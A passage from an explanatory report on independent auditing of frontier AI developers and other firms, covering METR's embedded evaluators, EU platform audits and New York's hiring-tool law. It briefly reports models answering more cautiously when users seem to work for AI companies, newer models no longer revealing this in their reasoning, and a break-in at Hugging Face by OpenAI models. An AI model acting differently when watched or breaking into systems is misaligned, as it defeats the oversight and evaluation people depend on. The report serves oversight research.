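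Misalignment is even harder to measure. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect a higher risk, which greatly weakens a finding of "low". Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The company's methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. After a "low" result, the chance that the risk is high is

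(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16

The auditor has learned very little, since the chance that the risk is high has only fallen from 20% to 16%. If the methods missed a high risk 10% of the time, the same result would bring that chance below 3%. Nobody knows the real miss rate for serious misalignment, because researchers have no confirmed cases to test their methods on.

Models may also behave differently for the people who examine them. In an experiment Krywko describes, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

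Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems. Both are right, so auditors need tests to look for dangers that haven't yet appeared in real use, and samples of real use to check those tests.

### Audits of large platforms in the EU

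The annual audits under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act face several of the same obstacles, but EU law requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. METR, by contrast, depended on Anthropic's agreement for each request in its November assessment.

A platform's auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they couldn't examine part of the platform's compliance, or couldn't reach an opinion on it, they must explain why in the report. An auditor of a frontier developer could follow the same rule when a commitment is too vague to test. METR does something similar when it marks itself "uncertain" about a claim.

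The Act requires platforms' measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" but doesn't specify how effective. Under the Commission's rules for the audits, a platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. That makes the auditor's work possible, but undemanding benchmarks make it easier for a platform to pass. The auditor therefore has to assess whether the benchmarks are good enough as well as whether the platform meets them.

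X's risk reports, for example, left out Grok. An auditor who checks only that X produced a risk assessment each year would find that it did. To notice the omission, the auditor has to draw up an independent list of what the assessment should cover.

The confidentiality rules are the most useful comparison. Under Article 42, a platform may remove sensitive information from the public version of its audit report, but it must send the complete version to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for removing the information. This lets somebody outside the company judge whether the redactions were justified.

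### Public evidence or expert intermediaries

In September, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She considers these valuable roles for outsiders to aim for, but says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too general to prove or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

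Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods in enough detail to find out whether they work. Scientists with no stake in a company's success could take part in setting standards. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

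Cotra accepts that some information has to stay private. When METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as she can.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It prefers to give outside experts deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. There is a safety argument for this as well as a commercial one. If a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research let five other companies do the same, publishing it would increase the safety risks.

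METR's reviews give some support to both positions. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR got those scores only because Anthropic trusted it with confidential data, so limiting investigators to public evidence would have hidden the acceleration. But METR then published an analysis that included the scores, which is what Cotra asks for.

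The case for publication is stronger for the February survey. Its questions were confidential, but anyone who reads them can see their worst flaw, which is that the lowest answer option was "<50%". METR described the questions in its review without Anthropic redacting anything. If Anthropic had published them in its risk report, any statistician could have raised the objection months earlier, and it is hard to see how a competitor or a terrorist would have benefited.

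Expert intermediaries are most convincing when the question has a clear answer. If an auditor reports that a named executive signed a release before the launch, readers don't need to see the signature, because any competent auditor would reach the same conclusion. Cotra's objection has less force here, and auditors can check such procedures now, even though the science of AI risk is immature. When the evidence is open to interpretation, another group of experts could easily reach a different conclusion, so readers need to see the evidence as well as the verdict. METR, for example, said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

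Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to provide the unredacted text, saying the information could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

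In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) replied that day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is sound as far as competition is concerned, since five MPs reading the document privately would not speed up a rival laboratory. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and the committee would need technical advice to understand the document. The government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on model safety and security, could provide that advice.

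## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

If the schools make an audit a condition of their contracts and leave Fernhill to arrange it, Fernhill's head of product chooses the auditor, agrees the fee, and decides which staff and records the auditor can see and whether to hire the same firm next year. The auditor's income then depends on Fernhill, even though the schools will rely on the report.

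### How a company can influence an honest auditor

The choice of auditor can bias the result even if nobody lies. Suppose Fernhill's procedure for urgent flags is weak, but the evidence is ambiguous enough that any one auditor has a 30% chance of passing it. If Fernhill sounds out three firms that judge independently and hires the most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The schools see only the hired firm's report and don't know that Fernhill approached the other two.

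Payment adds a second pressure, because an auditor that fails Fernhill may lose next year's fee. The pressure is greater if the auditor also sells Fernhill other services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do this work. Still, she appears to be right that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or specifying who is qualified to do them.

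A company that can end its relationship with an auditor has influence over it even when it pays nothing. In METR's early 2026 pilot with four large developers, any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its confidential information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Careful authors drop weak claims anyway, but readers can't check whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard.

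### Financial, social and legal independence

An auditor is financially independent if their income doesn't depend on what they find. They are socially independent if their friendships and career prospects don't depend on the people they audit. They are legally independent if the company can't take away their rights to see evidence, publish their findings and stay in the role. A government inspector who hopes to work for the company one day is legally independent but may not be socially independent.

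Evaluators of frontier AI disagree about how to achieve financial independence. METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does use a significant amount of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge customers for. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and also offers a monitoring product, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries.

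Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from AI companies' employees and discloses what share of Transluce's revenue they provide. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Even so, readers could suspect bias in a mild report on Anthropic or a harsh one on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

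### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Among other things, they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started.

The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within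 them.

Anthropic made a concession in giving up the veto, since it could have blocked METR's earlier reviews altogether. The limit on redactions may be weaker than it sounds. In its November assessment, METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering "any non-public information", which could include almost anything an embedded team learns. That assessment may have followed different terms, or the redaction categories may be very broad.

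Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets this standard less clearly, because it has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. The partnership probably brings in only a small part of such a large firm's revenue, but schools would want to know about a similar deal between Fernhill and its auditor.

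Embedded evaluators can catch problems that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face arose from a model much earlier in development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but the argument applies to any embedded evaluator.

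### The case that METR is too close

A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) responded to Amodei's promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges answered "No" and made four main objections.

Gyges considers social ties the most serious conflict of interest. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

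The second objection concerns money. Gyges values METR's free tokens at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a less direct link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

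METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. Banks can't expel the supervisors who work inside them, though Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

METR's policies answer part of this. METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments, and its ban on company money is stricter than Transluce's rule. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, also disclaimed the role that Gyges thinks METR can't perform, saying METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Anthropic's main answers are the access and the publication terms, which Gyges had not seen.

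The objection about numbers is the weakest. A small team that samples well can check thousands of decisions, although six people can't examine every kind of risk at once. The suspicion about the RAND grant is too speculative to matter much. The social ties are a stronger objection because METR confirms them. Readers who know about the ties can discount a judgement, but they can't work out from the disclosure how much to discount it.

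METR criticized Anthropic in October and November, which is some evidence of its independence. But its November finding of faster progress did little to test that independence. White (2026) told the UK committee that Anthropic broadly agrees with the finding, and Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down. A better test would be a finding that Anthropic disputes and that could delay one of its products.

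The October terms don't remove the objection about authority. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a law guaranteed that access, METR could contest a redaction without worrying that Anthropic might end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. METR's first task, for example, covers one large training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it.

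Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

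This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or an evaluator's misunderstanding, but it also weakens interviews as evidence. Under the same rule, an auditor who heard that Fernhill's reviewers mark whole pages of flags as read couldn't report this to the schools without independent proof or Fernhill's confirmation.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it reviews has a financial interest that a ban on fees wouldn't remove.

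### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of what happens when a law requires audits. The law, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Most of these tools score or rank applicants rather than generate content, so the law provides evidence about mandatory audits but not about generative AI itself.

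The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The employer has to publish that figure, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. Employers can still choose and pay their auditors. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

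In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that the students could find, but this isn't a compliance rate, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law.

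This discretion can also skew the published audits. An employer that gets a bad ratio can stop using the tool, or decide the law never covered it, and publish nothing. The published results could then look better than those of a typical tool, even if every auditor did honest work.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential cases. These cases are unconfirmed, but a few borderline judgements can't explain a difference that large.

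The department relied mostly on complaints, and it had received only two about these tools. The Comptroller made test calls about the tools to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of them didn't reach the right department. Better call routing would help only a little, because candidates who receive no notice may not know that a tool rejected them. The city had written rules on auditors' independence but rarely checked whether employers had an audit at all.

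### Whether companies act on findings

A company can also ignore an independent auditor's excellent work. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers had responded to outside evaluations. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

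They then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding.

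No such response was found for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may overstate how many findings companies ignored, because a developer may fix a flaw quietly, either to avoid advertising it or because its own staff had already found it. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The Belfer Center study can't show whether they quietly fixed half or none, and the evaluators who reported the problems can't tell either.

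Fernhill's schools could avoid this uncertainty by requiring Fernhill to answer every finding in writing within 30 days. Each answer would say what Fernhill will change and by when, or why it disagrees, and the auditor would check the changes later. The Belfer Center researchers recommend similar formal steps for frontier developers, based on oversight in sectors such as drugs, transport and finance.

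### Ways to oversee the auditors

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised body checks auditors' competence and impartiality | Raises fees; can't certify skill in measurements that nobody knows how to make |
| Public inspection of auditors | Officials re-examine finished audits and can punish poor work | Needs skilled staff and confidential evidence; finds faults late |
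| Assignment by a regulator | The company no longer chooses | Few qualified evaluators to assign; the regulator may choose badly |
| Pooled funding | The fee no longer comes directly from the company | Someone has to set the levy and control the pool |
| Insurer funding | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a danger | Insurers care mainly about losses they would have to cover |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors must wait before joining a company they examined | Shrinks a small pool of experts; leaves friendships intact |
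| Government evaluators inside companies | The company can't expel them | Low public pay, political pressure and growing closeness to staff |

The best evidence for assignment and pooled funding comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

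The share of plants that auditors falsely reported as meeting the pollution standard fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Rechecking also works better for a chimney than for a frontier model, since a second team can measure the smoke again but can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Fernhill's review times are easier to recheck than that risk, so the same approach could work well for them.

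Having a regulator assign auditors would achieve less among frontier AI evaluators at present. If the regulator picked at random from a list of four or five organisations, it would often pick one that already had ties to the company being audited. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Accreditation would help buyers who can't judge an auditor themselves. Desai recommends it where appropriate, along with conflict of interest disclosures and independent quality reviews, but warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller firms. Evaluators have also started to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy, and Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with it. However, a forum of evaluators may hesitate to punish its own members.

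The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. The rate is still high for a profession with detailed standards and legal duties of independence. AI auditors have far fewer of either.

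Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate audits of the companies they cover. But an insurer that limits its payout to $10 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. It may also ignore harms that rarely lead to claims, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

Government evaluators would have the legal authority that METR lacks, but they could still become too friendly with the company. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its bank supervision. He found that its supervisors, some of whom worked inside the banks, had often been too deferential. A government could limit this by rotating evaluators every few years, although each replacement would need months to learn how the company works.

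Fernhill's schools could fix the simplest problem without a new public body by choosing the auditor jointly, paying the fee through a small surcharge on their subscriptions and having the report sent to them and Fernhill on the same day. They would need expert help to choose well. Fernhill would still control access to its records, so the contract should let the schools leave without penalty if Fernhill refuses to give the auditor a document the audit needs.
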